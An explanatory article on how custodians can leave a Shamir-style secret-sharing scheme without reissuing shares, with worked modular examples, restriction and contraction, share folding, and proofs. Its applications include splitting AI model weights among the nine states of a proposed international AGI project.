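# Removing a custodian from a secret-shared key or AI model without reissuing shares

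## What does it mean to share a key or a model among custodians?

Secret sharing is a set of cryptographic methods for dividing a piece of data among several holders so that only certain groups of them can reconstruct it. The data is usually a key, a number that decrypts files, signs payments or authorises a command. Each holder, whether a person, a company or a government, is called a custodian, and the private piece it keeps is called a share. The idea dates from 1979, when Adi Shamir, in *How to Share a Secret*, and G. R. Blakley published separate methods. More recently, writers on AI policy have proposed splitting model weights in the same way. Weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a full copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, so splitting them looks like a way to stop any party from running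 it alone.

An executive who holds a share may resign, a trustee may die, or a state may withdraw from a treaty. The obvious remedy is to issue everyone a new share, but that requires cooperation from people who may be hard to reach or at odds with one another. It therefore matters what a group can do while the remaining custodians keep their existing shares. Shamir listed easy removal as an advantage of his method, because an organisation can delete one share without changing the others. He noted in brackets, however, that a share counts as deleted only when the departing executive has made it completely inaccessible, even to themselves. Much of the difficulty lies in that condition, because a custodian can stop taking part and still have the old share. Whether the custodian still takes part is a separate question from whether the old share is still useful, and the answers often differ.

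### Shamir's threshold scheme

Shamir began with a puzzle from a combinatorics textbook. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups of five cannot lack the key to the same lock, because together they have at least six members and must be able to open the cabinet. The cabinet therefore needs one lock for each of the 462 possible groups of five, and each scientist must carry 252 keys, one for each group that excludes them. Both numbers grow exponentially as the team grows.

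Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of locks. In a t-of-n scheme, any t of the n custodians can recover the secret, and any t − 1 of them learn nothing about it. This works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree at most t − 1. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, makes the secret the polynomial's value at zero, picks the other coefficients at random, and gives each custodian the polynomial's value at a different point.

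Take five custodians, a threshold of three and the secret 7. All arithmetic is modulo 31, which means that only the remainder after division by 31 counts, so that 40 becomes 9. Suppose the dealer draws the random coefficients 5 and 2. The polynomial is then f(x) = 7 + 5x + 2x², and the custodians receive these shares:

| Custodian (x) | 7 + 5x + 2x² | Share (modulo 31) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
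| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 9 |
| 4 | 59 | 28 |
| 5 | 82 | 20 |

To recover the secret, custodians 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results, which gives 42 − 75 + 9 = −24, or 7 modulo 31. The multipliers come from the standard formula for finding a parabola's value at zero from three of its points. They depend on which custodians take part, not on their shares, so anyone can compute them. Custodians 1, 3 and 5 would instead use 29, 22 and 12 and get 406 + 198 + 240 = 844, which is also 7 modulo 31.

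If only custodians 1 and 2 pool their shares, they can use the same calculation to learn that the secret equals f(3) − 2, where f(3) is the share they lack. That share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 30, and each value gives a different secret. If it were 10, the secret would be 8, and the polynomial 8 + 19x + 18x² would fit the two known shares as well as the real one does. More computing power would not help them, because their two shares contain no information about the secret.

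Modular arithmetic is essential to this. If the dealer had used ordinary non-negative whole numbers, without wrapping round at 31, the shares 14 and 25 would leave custodians 1 and 2 with just four candidates for the secret: 3, 5, 7 and 9. Shamir therefore required a prime modulus larger than both the secret and the number of custodians, with random coefficients drawn evenly from the whole range. The prime 31 is convenient for working by hand, but real keys need far larger numbers, because a stranger could guess a secret below 31 in at most 31 tries.

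For guarding a key, Shamir recommended setting n = 2t − 1. In the 3-of-5 example, which fits this rule, the group can lose two shares and still recover the secret, while a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. The threshold also determines who can block recovery. Any three of the five custodians form a blocking set, a group whose refusal to cooperate leaves the others with too few shares to recover the secret. Shamir thought this suited people who distrust one another, because a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can stop it, whereas requiring unanimous consent lets any one member paralyse the group.

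### Which groups can recover the secret

Requiring a minimum number of custodians is only one possible rule for recovering the secret. The general way to describe a rule is to list every group that can recover it. Each group is an authorised set, and the list is the access structure. For the 3-of-5 scheme, the list has sixteen entries: ten groups of three, five groups of four, and all five custodians together. The ten groups of three are enough to define the access structure because they are the minimal authorised sets, which can no longer recover the secret if any member is removed.

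*An Efficient Method for Realizing Contractions of Access Structures in Cloud Storage* (Feng and Zhang, 2023) gives the standard definition, which adds the condition that an access structure must be monotone, meaning that adding members to an authorised set never makes it unauthorised. This condition follows from what shares are. If custodians 1, 2 and 3 can compute the secret, then custodians 1, 2, 3 and 4 can compute it too, by ignoring share 4. No way of preparing the shares can prevent that. Under a treaty, a particular state's presence may void a decision, and a machine that checks identities may enforce that rule, but the protection then comes from the machine rather than from the shares.

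Every monotone list has a secret-sharing scheme that implements it, a result Feng and Zhang credit to Ito and colleagues. One crude construction works for any such list. For each minimal authorised set, the dealer splits the secret afresh into random numbers that add up to it, one per member. The members of that set can add their numbers to recover the secret, while any group that does not contain a complete set is missing at least one random number from every sum. The drawback is that a custodian who belongs to many minimal sets has to store many numbers.

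The theorems about removing custodians use a few more terms for grading schemes. A scheme is perfect if every authorised set recovers the secret with certainty and every other set learns nothing. More exactly, the probability that an unauthorised group holds any given combination of shares must be the same whatever the secret is. Villar (2025), in the university lecture notes *Distributed Protocols*, describes a weaker kind of scheme called computational secret sharing, where an unauthorised group could in principle work out the secret but would first have to solve a problem such as factoring a very large number.

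A scheme is ideal if it is perfect and each share is no larger than the secret. In a perfect scheme, the share of any custodian who belongs to some minimal authorised set must be at least as large as the secret. In the example, custodians 1 and 2 face 31 equally likely secrets, and adding share 3 narrows these to one, so share 3 must have at least 31 possible values.

A scheme is linear if the dealer produces shares, and the custodians recover the secret, using nothing but addition and multiplication by publicly known numbers. Villar puts this in terms of vectors. Each custodian has a public vector, which in Shamir's scheme is (1, x, x²) when the threshold is three. The dealer has a private vector, here (7, 5, 2), and a share is the dot product of the two. For custodian 3 that gives 1·7 + 3·5 + 9·2 = 40, or 9 modulo 31. A group is authorised exactly when its members' public vectors can combine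 to make (1, 0, 0), the vector that picks out the secret. For custodians 1, 2 and 3:

3·(1, 1, 1) − 3·(1, 2, 4) + 1·(1, 3, 9) = (1, 0, 0)

These are the multipliers described earlier. Whether a group can recover the secret depends on which vectors its members hold between them, so anyone can check this without seeing any shares.

Linearity also lets custodians calculate with a secret without ever assembling it. If each of the five doubles their own share, without communicating with the others, the results (28, 19, 18, 25 and 9) are valid shares of 14, twice the original secret. *NOMAI* (2026), a design for training a model across many parties while keeping its weights private, relies on this property of Shamir's scheme. Multiplying two shared secrets is harder because the product lies on a polynomial of higher degree, and the parties need an extra step to reduce the degree.

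### A developer and four trustees

Suppose an AI developer wants outside consent before anyone can recover a key, but does not want outsiders to recover it without the developer. A suitable rule is that a group can recover the key if and only if it includes the developer and at least two of four trustees. This gives six minimal authorised sets, each consisting of the developer and a different pair of trustees.

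A plain threshold can't express this rule, because the developer and two trustees can recover the secret, but the four trustees can't do so without the developer, even though they are the larger group. The developer alone can block recovery, as can any three trustees together.

One way to build it is with weights. Shamir suggested giving important people several points on the curve, so that a company president might hold three, a vice-president two and an ordinary executive one. Here the developer would hold three points and each trustee one, with five points needed to recover the secret. The developer and any two trustees could recover it, but the four trustees together would have only four points, as would the developer and one trustee. The developer's share is three times the size of the secret, so the scheme is not ideal.

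A neater construction splits the secret into two parts. The dealer picks a random number, say 12, and gives it to the developer. Subtracting 12 from the secret 7 leaves −5, which is 26 modulo 31, and the dealer shares 26 among the trustees with a 2-of-4 Shamir scheme. On the line 26 + 10x, the trustees' shares are 5, 15, 25 and 4. Trustees 1 and 2 recover 26 by computing 2·5 − 15 = −5, and adding the developer's 12 gives 38, which is 7 modulo 31. All four trustees together can find 26, but without the developer's random number they learn nothing about the secret. The developer and one trustee have only a single point on an unknown line, so they cannot determine 26. Everyone stores one number modulo 31, so this version is ideal, and it is also linear.

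Some rules have no ideal scheme. If four custodians have weights 1, 1, 1 and 2 and must reach a total of 3, at least one of them must hold a share larger than the secret.

### Nine states and one model

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes applying secret sharing to AI on a much larger scale. Forethought studies how societies might handle the arrival of very advanced AI, and this research note, dated 26 January, is by the philosopher William MacAskill. He also posted it as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

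The plan follows the example of Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. It names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and would decide most matters alone. The other members would have a real say over a few major decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) calls this limited influence the core idea of the plan.

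Forethought proposes, "if technically feasible", encrypting the weights and distributing parts to the founding members, so that two thirds of those members must agree to decryption. This is meant to guard against defection by the United States, where half of the computing capacity would be located, for example if it took full control of the project's data centres once AGI existed. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought names Shamir's scheme "or a similar method" as a way to split the weights among members.

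Two thirds of nine is six, so this reference reads the arrangement as a 6-of-9 scheme with one share per state. Forethought does not describe a scheme in those terms, but the two-thirds rule requires something like it. If each state simply kept a different ninth of the encrypted file, six states would be missing a third of it.

Under the 6-of-9 reading, there are 84 minimal authorised sets, and any four states can block. The United States needs five partners. This design favours secrecy more than the 3-of-5 example does, because it withstands the exposure of five shares but the loss of only three.

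It also fits poorly with the note's own voting rules. Releasing weights counts as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the weighted vote and two thirds of the founding members. With 52% of the votes, the United States could veto any release. The shares would give it no such veto, because 28 of the 84 minimal sets leave it out. If six other states chose to ignore the treaty, they could decrypt the weights without American consent. To make the shares match the votes, the drafters would need the developer-and-trustees pattern, with the United States in the developer's place and any five of the other eight states as trustees. The United States still could not act alone, but it could withhold the model indefinitely. The choice depends on whether the members are more afraid that six other states will ignore the treaty or that the United States will withhold the model.

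Forethought describes the note as "more like work-in-progress" than its usual publications, says MacAskill does not currently plan to pursue this line of research, and warns that the specifics are almost certainly off. According to a footnote in the newsletter edition, he has grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable since first writing the note. The proposal is useful here as a concrete case, with named custodians who have reasons to distrust one another. The draft treaty in its appendix contains no clause on what happens to a founding member's part if that member leaves.

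### The weights, a key, or the power to run the model

"Sharing a model" can mean several things, and a custodian's departure has different consequences in each case. In the plainest sense, the custodians hold the weights themselves in divided form. A dealer could apply Shamir's scheme to each weight separately, giving every custodian a share as large as the model. Or each custodian could hold a piece of the network. Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind studied the second arrangement in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018). In their two-party illustration, one party keeps the first layer and the other keeps the rest, so every use of the model requires both parties.

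Unlike Shamir's shares, each of these pieces is a working part of the model, so a party who has most of the network might retrain the missing part instead of asking for it. Martic and colleagues therefore treat the difficulty of that retraining as an upper limit on the method's security. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) explore a more recent version of the idea, in which many participants train and serve a network together but none ever has the full weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) groups model splitting with other techniques as "shared model governance", which it defines as requiring all parties to agree to training or use, a stricter condition than Forethought's two thirds.

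A developer might instead encrypt the weights and share only the short key that unlocks them, called the "wrapping key" from here on. Cryptographers usually reserve that term for a key that encrypts other keys, and call one that encrypts data a data encryption key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a related idea, model locking, in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body controls the decryption keys. The paper presents locking as a way to delay or control deployment, but not as a complete safeguard, because it does not prevent misuse inside the authorised environment.

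Custodians may also share the power to permit or stop the model's operation, which does not always go with possession of the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a country with a lawful copy of an open model may still be unable to run it. For Kimi K3, whose weights are public, the developer Moonshot recommends configurations of 64 or more AI accelerators. Conversely, a government that can cut off a data centre can stop a model running there without holding its weights, and Forethought's plan includes kill switches alongside the divided weights. Permission to run can take the form of a digital signature under a shared key. As Villar explains, each custodian can use a share to produce a partial signature, and enough partial signatures combine into a valid one. Six states could therefore authorise a model to start without ever assembling the signing key.

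## Who can recover the secret after a custodian leaves and no share is reissued?

Who can recover the secret depends on whether the departing custodian's share is revealed or used again. Suppose custodian 5 leaves a 3-of-5 scheme in which the secret is 7 and the shares are 14, 25, 9, 28 and 20. If custodian 5 keeps the 20 private and nobody uses it again, recovering the secret takes any three of the remaining four custodians. If custodian 5 announces the 20 when leaving, the remaining custodians all know one of the three shares needed, so any two of them can recover the secret. The secret and the other four shares do not change in either case.

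Cryptographers call the access structure that remains after a silent departure the restriction, and the one that remains after an announcement the contraction. Both definitions apply to any monotone access structure. Write Γ for the original list of authorised sets, Q for the custodians who leave, and A for any group of those who stay. Then:

- A belongs to the restriction if A is in Γ.
- A belongs to the contraction if A and Q together are in Γ.

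Feng and Zhang take the definition of contraction from Keith Martin's *New Secret Sharing Schemes from Old* (1993). *Updating the Parameters of a Threshold Scheme by Minimal Broadcast* (Barwick, Jackson and Martin, 2005) explains that, in practice, restriction is the effect of discarding the departing shares and contraction is the effect of broadcasting them. If several custodians leave and only some publish their shares, a remaining group can recover the secret when the group and the publishers together make up an authorised set, regardless of the order in which the custodians left.

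On a list of minimal authorised sets, a restriction removes every set that contains the leaver. A contraction deletes the leaver from every set, then drops any set that has become redundant. Feng and Zhang give an example with four custodians and two minimal sets, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}. If custodian 4 publishes, the minimal sets become {1, 2} and {1, 3}. If custodian 2 leaves silently, only {1, 3, 4} remains. If custodian 2 publishes instead, the sets become {1, 4} and {1, 3, 4}, and the second is redundant because it contains the first. Custodian 3 then belongs to no minimal set, so nobody needs share 3. This happens because custodians 2 and 3 hold the same number in Feng and Zhang's construction, so publishing share 2 also reveals share 3, even though custodian 3 has not left.

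Voting theorists study the same two operations under other names. Hameed and Slinko (2013), in *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes*, treat authorised sets as winning coalitions, and call the restriction a subgame and the contraction a reduced game. In voting terms, a custodian who leaves without publishing their share counts as a permanent no vote, while one who publishes it counts as a permanent yes. One of their examples is the UN Security Council, where, as they state the rule, a resolution needs the votes of at least nine of the fifteen members, including all five permanent members. If a permanent member's vote were missing for good, no resolution could pass. If that vote always counted as yes, a resolution would need only the other four permanent members and any four of the ten elected members.

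Neither operation damages the secrecy of a perfect scheme. *Secret Sharing in the Rank Metric* (Dinesen, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) confirms this for a generalisation that replaces sets of custodians with vector spaces. In the 3-of-5 example, custodian 1 knows their own share, 14, and the published share, 20. These are two points on an unknown parabola, so all 31 secrets remain equally likely. The paper also proves that restriction and contraction are dual, so the two swap roles for blocking sets. After a silent departure from the 3-of-5 scheme, two refusals are enough to block the other custodians, whereas after a publication it still takes three.

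### Thresholds

For a t-of-n scheme, Barwick and colleagues give both results as theorems from earlier work. One silent departure leaves a t-of-(n − 1) scheme, and one published share leaves a (t − 1)-of-(n − 1) scheme. More generally, if m custodians leave and j of them publish their shares, the result is

(t − j)-of-(n − m).

The formula requires at least t − j custodians to remain; otherwise, nobody can recover the secret. It also requires j to be smaller than t, because t published shares reveal the secret to anyone who reads them. If custodians 4 and 5 leave the 3-of-5 scheme, the other three have a 3-of-3 scheme if neither publishes a share and a 2-of-3 scheme if one does. If both publish, any one of the three can recover the secret alone.

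The remaining custodians can also publish the leaver's share. In Shamir's scheme, any t of them can compute it, because their points determine the whole polynomial. For example, custodians 1, 2 and 3 can compute 3·14 − 8·25 + 6·9 = −104, which is 20 modulo 31. They need to do this without letting anyone see all three of their shares, since that person could also compute the secret. Instead of the leaver's share, they could publish a point that no custodian ever held, such as f(6) = 16, which would also lower the threshold by one.

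After a silent departure, the remaining custodians can still lower the threshold by publishing a share, but they cannot take that share back, and no announcement can raise the threshold again. Contraction only requires that all the remaining custodians know the departing share, so the leaver can send it to each of them privately. If the leaver posts it publicly, a thief who steals shares from the others also needs one fewer.

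The restriction theorem and a set of slides by one of the same authors, *Dynamic access policies for unconditionally secure secret sharing schemes* (Martin, 2005), make different assumptions about the leaver. The theorem treats the departing share as discarded, while Martin notes that most schemes for changing access assume that people who leave are no longer trusted. The slides therefore appear to contradict the theorem. Martin lists the change from t-of-n to (t − 1)-of-(n − 1) as one that keeps the secret, but says that the secret must change if the scheme is to become t-of-(n − 1). Custodians 1, 2 and 5 could recover the secret before the departure, and they still can if custodian 5 has kept the share, 20, even if the other custodians intend to exclude that group and leave it off their list. Publishing the share raises no such conflict, because no group loses the ability to recover the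 secret.

### Six of nine states

Forethought's plan does not say whether its two-thirds rule for decryption should apply to the nine founding members or to however many remain. If the threshold stays at six, silence is always the right way to leave. If the rule follows the current membership, the founders need a different threshold after most departures:

| States left | Scheme if every leaver stays silent | Two thirds, rounded up | Shares to publish |
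|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6-of-9 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 6-of-8 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 6-of-7 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6-of-6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | nobody can decrypt | 4 | 2 |

If one state leaves without publishing its share, six of the remaining eight must agree to decrypt. This fits the treaty's two-thirds rule, because two thirds of eight is a little over five. Publishing the share would be a mistake, since five of the eight could then decrypt, which is less than two thirds. After a second state leaves, the rule requires five of the remaining seven, and the states can reach that threshold only if exactly one of the two departed states' shares is published. If neither is published, six of the seven must agree, so any two can block decryption. If both are published, any four of the seven can decrypt, which is barely more than half.

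After three silent departures, the scheme is 6-of-6. Each remaining state can then veto access, and losing a single share, through a fire or a forgotten password, ends access permanently. To return to a two-thirds threshold, the six must publish two points on the polynomial, which they can still compute without the leavers because six shares determine it. They must do this before a fourth silent departure, after which the five remaining states could neither decrypt the model nor compute a missing share without help from a state that has left. A treaty that relies on publication should therefore require it early, while the group still has more shares than it needs.

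Publishing a share weakens secrecy. After one share is published, a spy who has stolen four others still learns nothing about the secret, but a spy who has stolen five can now recover it. Publication is permanent, so the states would be accepting this weaker protection for as long as the secret matters.

By the same arithmetic, no standing instruction to leavers, whether "always publish" or "never publish", can maintain a two-thirds rule. The required threshold falls by two for every three members who leave, so the first and fourth leavers should publish nothing and the second, third, fifth and sixth should each publish a share. Whether a state should publish would therefore depend on how many others had left before it.

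### When the developer leaves

When custodians have unequal roles, losing one of them can make the secret unrecoverable, which a threshold alone does not show. In the developer-and-trustees scheme, the developer holds 12, and four trustees hold shares of 26 such that any two of them can recover 26. Every minimal authorised set contains the developer, so the trustees cannot recover the secret without the developer. Hameed and Slinko call such a participant a vetoer.

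If the developer falls silent, the restriction is empty, so nobody can recover the secret. The trustees can't work out the missing 12 from their own shares, because then they could also compute the secret without the developer. If the developer publishes the 12, any two trustees can recover the secret without the developer's consent, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

A trustee's departure has a much smaller effect. If trustee 4 leaves silently, recovery needs the developer and two of the other three trustees. If trustee 4 publishes their share, which is 4, the developer needs only one of the other three. For example, trustee 1 can combine their own share, 5, with the published share to find 26, and the developer adds 12 to recover the secret.

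The same holds when custodians have different weights. If a custodian leaves silently, its weight is no longer available, but the total weight needed to recover the secret stays the same. If it publishes its share, the required total falls by its weight. When the developer, with a weight of 3, publishes, the required total drops from 5 to 2, which any two trustees can reach.

A nine-state treaty would face this problem if it gave the United States the developer's place, with a veto over decryption. If the United States then left without revealing its share, the remaining eight states could never decrypt the model from their own shares, even if they all agreed. If it published its share, any five of the eight could decrypt the model, although a two-thirds majority of eight requires six. Under a plain 6-of-9 scheme, the United States leaving would be no harder to handle than any other member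 leaving. A veto-holder's exit needs an arrangement made beforehand, such as leaving a sealed copy of its share with a third party, but whoever keeps that copy also becomes a custodian.

### Folding the departing share into the others

After custodian 5 announces its share, 20, somebody has to store it, because two custodians can't recover the secret without it. Feng and Zhang found a way to avoid this extra storage. Each remaining custodian combines the announced share with their own and keeps only the result.

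In Shamir's scheme, this is easiest to see with a second polynomial. The remaining custodians choose one that equals 0 at zero and 20 at custodian 5's point. The simplest is 4x. Each custodian subtracts the value of 4x at their own point from their share, so custodian 1 subtracts 4, custodian 2 subtracts 8, and so on. The new shares lie on the polynomial (7 + 5x + 2x²) − 4x = 7 + x + 2x². Its value at zero is still 7, because 4x is 0 there. Its value at 5 is 62, or 0 modulo 31. Everyone now knows that custodian 5's share is zero without having to record it, and a zero share adds nothing to the sum that recovers the secret.

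For linear schemes in general, Feng and Zhang use the custodians' public vectors. Let *i* be a remaining custodian with share sᵢ, and *n* the departing one with share sₙ. Write hᵢₖ and hₙₖ for the *k*th entries of their vectors. The new share is

sᵢ′ = sᵢ − (hᵢₖ / hₙₖ) · sₙ

The custodians must all choose the same position *k*, which can be any position from the second onward where the leaver's vector has a non-zero entry. Such a position always exists if the leaver belongs to some minimal set and could not recover the secret alone. In the example, custodian x's vector is (1, x, x²), so custodian 5's is (1, 5, 25). With *k* = 2, the fraction is x/5, and multiplying it by 20 gives 4x, the same correction as before.

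The folded shares are already valid, but they don't yet look like ordinary shares in a 2-of-4 scheme, because they lie on a parabola. Since that parabola is zero at 5, it factors into (1 − x/5)(7 − 10x). Dividing each folded share by its value of 1 − x/5 leaves a point on the line 7 − 10x. Division modulo 31 also gives whole numbers, so in practice the four custodians multiply by the public factors 9, 12, 18 and 5:

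| Custodian | Old share | After subtracting 4x | Public factor | Rescaled share, on 7 − 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 28 |
| 2 | 25 | 17 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | 28 | 18 | 8 |
| 4 | 28 | 12 | 5 | 29 |

Custodians 1 and 2 can now recover the secret as they would with any straight line, by doubling custodian 1's share and subtracting custodian 2's: 2·28 − 18 = 38, which is 7 modulo 31. The rescaling is optional and doesn't affect who can recover the secret.

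Feng and Zhang prove that folding gives exactly the contraction, with no group added or left out. The idea of the proof shows up in the numbers. Before the departure, custodians 1, 2 and 5 would recover the secret with the multipliers 18, 19 and 26:

18·14 + 19·25 + 26·20 = 1247, which is 7 modulo 31.

After folding but before rescaling, custodians 1 and 2 use the same two multipliers and need no third term:

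18·10 + 19·17 = 503, which is also 7 modulo 31.

Folding has already put the right amount of share 5 into the other two. This works for every group because the public vectors must combine to (1, 0, 0), so the entries in position *k* must cancel, and that fixes how much of the leaver's share the group needs. Conversely, any group that can recover the secret from folded shares could already have recovered it from its old shares and the leaver's, so folding gives no group more power than the announcement did.

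When several custodians leave and publish, the others can repeat the procedure for each leaver or handle all the leavers at once. To handle them at once, they replace the fraction with a small matrix, which they build from the leavers' public vectors and invert. The leavers must not form an authorised set, because their announcements would then already have revealed the secret.

The remaining custodians can fold without communicating, but everyone who takes part in recovery must have folded in the correct share. If custodian 1 has folded and custodian 2 has not, their usual calculation is 18·10 + 19·25 = 655, and they get 4 instead of 7. They cannot tell from the result that it is wrong. A dishonest leaver can cause the same problem. If custodian 5 had announced 21 instead of 20, custodians 1 and 2 would have recovered 2 even though they folded correctly. Feng and Zhang assume that cloud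 servers may be curious but follow instructions, and they leave malicious servers as an open problem. In a plain threshold scheme with at least t custodians left, t of them can detect a false announcement by computing the departing share before anyone folds and comparing it with the announced value.

### What the published share costs to keep

Feng and Zhang compare folding with three other ways of achieving a contraction. One, which they attribute to Martin's 1993 paper, treats a scheme as a table with a row for every combination of secret and random numbers and a column for each custodian. In the 3-of-5 example, the table has 31³ = 29,791 rows. When custodian 5 publishes 20, only the 961 rows with a 20 in the last column remain possible, and the others can delete that column. If custodian 1 then looks up their share, 14, 31 rows are left, one for each secret. Adding a second custodian's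 share, 25, leaves a single row. The remaining shares don't change, but the custodians need to know which rows to use, so Feng and Zhang extend the method by placing the departing share in public storage.

Nikov and Nikova's method, as Feng and Zhang describe it, gives each remaining custodian a private copy of every departing share. No outside storage has to stay online, but each custodian holds m + 1 numbers after m departures. Feng and Zhang also consider a version that reduces storage by having only some custodians keep copies. For a t-of-n scheme, n − t + 1 copies of each departing share are enough, because any group large enough to recover the secret must include someone with a copy.

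They tested all four methods on an 8-of-10 scheme with a million secrets of 16 bits each. One custodian's shares take up 2 megabytes, so the original system needs 20. Recomputing the totals from the formulas in their comparison table gives these figures, in megabytes:

| Method | 1 leaver | 4 leavers | 7 leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold into existing shares | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Keep departing shares in public storage | 20 | 20 | 20 |
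| Copy to just enough custodians | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Copy to every remaining custodian | 36 | 60 | 48 |

A formula in Feng and Zhang's text doesn't match their table. Folding should save 1.9073 binary megabytes for each custodian who leaves, which is the size of one custodian's shares, but the formula has 1.0973, apparently because two digits were swapped. For seven leavers, it would put the remaining storage at 11.4 binary megabytes instead of 5.7. The methods rank the same either way.

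Storage is negligible for a 32-byte key, and a public noticeboard is simpler and easier to check. Storage becomes important when the shares are as large as a model. If the custodians hold shares of the weights themselves, and the weights fill a terabyte, copying every departing share to everyone means each remaining custodian must store another terabyte per departure. With folding, they need no extra space, although each must receive the departing terabyte once and process it.

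### Why contraction is not revocation

After a contraction, more groups can recover the secret than before. In the 3-of-5 example, five groups among the remaining four custodians could already recover it without custodian 5's help (the four groups of three, and all four together). Once custodian 5's share, 20, is public, the six pairs can too, for a total of eleven groups. No group loses the ability to recover the secret. Custodian 5's help no longer adds anything, but only because everybody already has that share.

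Feng and Zhang give a medical example of when somebody might want this. A patient, Alice, encrypts her health records so that only a respiratory physician in branch 1 of hospital A can read them. Her doctor finds the case difficult and wants to consult colleagues in other branches, so Alice removes "branch 1" from the rule, and respiratory physicians throughout the hospital can now read the file. The system uses attribute-based encryption, in which a user's private key opens a file if the user has the right attributes. Secret sharing enforces the rule, with attributes in place of custodians, and removing an attribute is a contraction. Only the patient has the extra key that permits the change, so the server can't widen access on its own.

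Feng and Zhang also timed this version. By their fitted formulas, removing one attribute from a rule with 100 takes about 90 milliseconds, compared with 288 for decrypting the file and encrypting it again. The speedup is larger for people who read the file later. With seven of ten attributes removed from a rule that required eight, decryption took about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 20 if the server had attached the removed attributes' data to the file instead of folding it in.

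Contraction would not work if Alice wanted to shut out a doctor who could already read the file, because it makes more users eligible to decrypt. Feng and Zhang distinguish it from revocation, which takes away a user's ability to decrypt. They cite a revocable scheme that instead adds attributes to every authorised set, so that some users no longer qualify.

More recently, *Secret Sharing with Additive Access Structures from Correlated Random Variables* (Miller and Chou, 2026) also studies access that only grows, so a group that becomes authorised stays authorised. A dealer shares a secret using public messages and correlated random data that the dealer and custodians already hold. New authorised sets appear over time, and the dealer learns of each change only when it happens. Miller and Chou prove that, at every step, the dealer can match the best known secret rate (roughly, the number of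 secret bits per unit of random data) for an access structure that never changes.

Publishing a departing custodian's share helps keep the secret recoverable as members leave. This suits a trustee who retires on good terms, or a state whose departure would leave too few others to decrypt. It doesn't protect the group from a member expelled because the others no longer trust them, and neither does leaving the share unpublished, unless no copy of it survives.

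## Can an old share be made useless while the secret stays the same?

The remaining custodians cannot make an old share useless just by issuing themselves new ones. Suppose custodian 5 leaves the 3-of-5 scheme and keeps the share, 20. The other four could draw a new polynomial that also has the value 7 at zero and give one another fresh shares in a 3-of-4 scheme. Custodian 5's share is then useless in the new scheme. But if custodians 3 and 4 still have their old shares, 9 and 28, they and custodian 5 can compute 10·9 − 15·28 + 6·20 = −210 from the old shares alone. This is 7 modulo 31, which is still the secret.

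Barwick and colleagues prove a general version of this in Lemma 7 of their 2005 paper. If some group could recover the old secret but must not be able to recover the new one, the two secrets must be statistically independent, which means that knowing the old one doesn't change how likely each possible value of the new one is.

This rules out keeping the old secret, and it also rules out doubling it or applying any other public formula, even a complicated one, because anyone who can compute the old secret can apply the formula too. Changing only half of the digits leaves the other half exposed. Adding a random number works. If the old secret is 7 and the custodians add a number chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 30, the result modulo 31 is equally likely to be any number in that range, as long as the leaver and any accomplices never learn the added number.

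### The proof

The proof uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A secret that is equally likely to be any of 31 numbers has an entropy of about 4.95 bits. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X for someone who knows Y, and extra knowledge can never increase this average.

Let K be the old secret and K′ the new one. Let A be the old shares of a group that was authorised before the change and must not be authorised after it, and let B be whatever public message brings the change about. Then:

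H(K′) = H(K′ | A, B) ≤ H(K′ | A) = H(K′ | A, K) ≤ H(K′ | K) ≤ H(K′)

The first equality holds because the new scheme is perfect, so an unauthorised group learns nothing about K′ even after reading the public message. Removing the message can't reduce the group's uncertainty, which gives the first inequality. The second equality holds because the group can already compute K from A. Removing A can't reduce uncertainty either, and the last step holds because knowing K can't make K′ harder to guess. The chain starts and ends at H(K′), so all its terms are equal. Therefore H(K′ | K) = H(K′), which is the definition of independence.

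If the secret stayed the same, K′ would equal K, so H(K′ | K) would be zero. H(K′) would then also be zero, which means anyone could already work out the secret.

The argument holds regardless of how the custodians got their new shares. Settling for computational secrecy wouldn't help, because the excluded group only has to run the ordinary recovery calculation on shares it already holds.

In *Threshold Schemes with Disenrollment*, Blakley, Blakley and colleagues (1993) proved a related result for schemes that change the key at every removal. In these schemes, t − 1 remaining custodians and the most recently removed custodian can together recover every earlier key. To stay hidden from that group, a new key must therefore be independent of all the earlier ones.

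### What a removal does to the threshold

Suppose m custodians leave a t-of-n scheme, where m is less than t. If the secret stays the same and everyone keeps their old share, those m and any t − m of the remaining custodians can still recover the secret. So if the leavers count as possible colluders, the threshold among the remaining custodians cannot be above t − m.

Barwick and colleagues state that when a change from t-of-n to t′-of-n′ adds no members, the secret can stay the same only if t − t′ ≥ n − n′. The threshold must therefore fall by at least as much as the membership does. Publishing all m shares meets this limit exactly.

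*Optimal Updating of Ideal Threshold Schemes* (Barwick, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) also works out how short the public message can be for the changes that an ideal scheme allows. In Martin's tabulation of the bound, the message must be at least as long as the secret multiplied by t − t′ or by n′ − t′ + 1, whichever is smaller. Usually that means publishing one share for each step down in the threshold. The message can be shorter if the old scheme required every share. If two custodians leave a 5-of-5 scheme, for example, the other three need only the single number that the two missing shares would have contributed to the recovery sum, rather than both shares.

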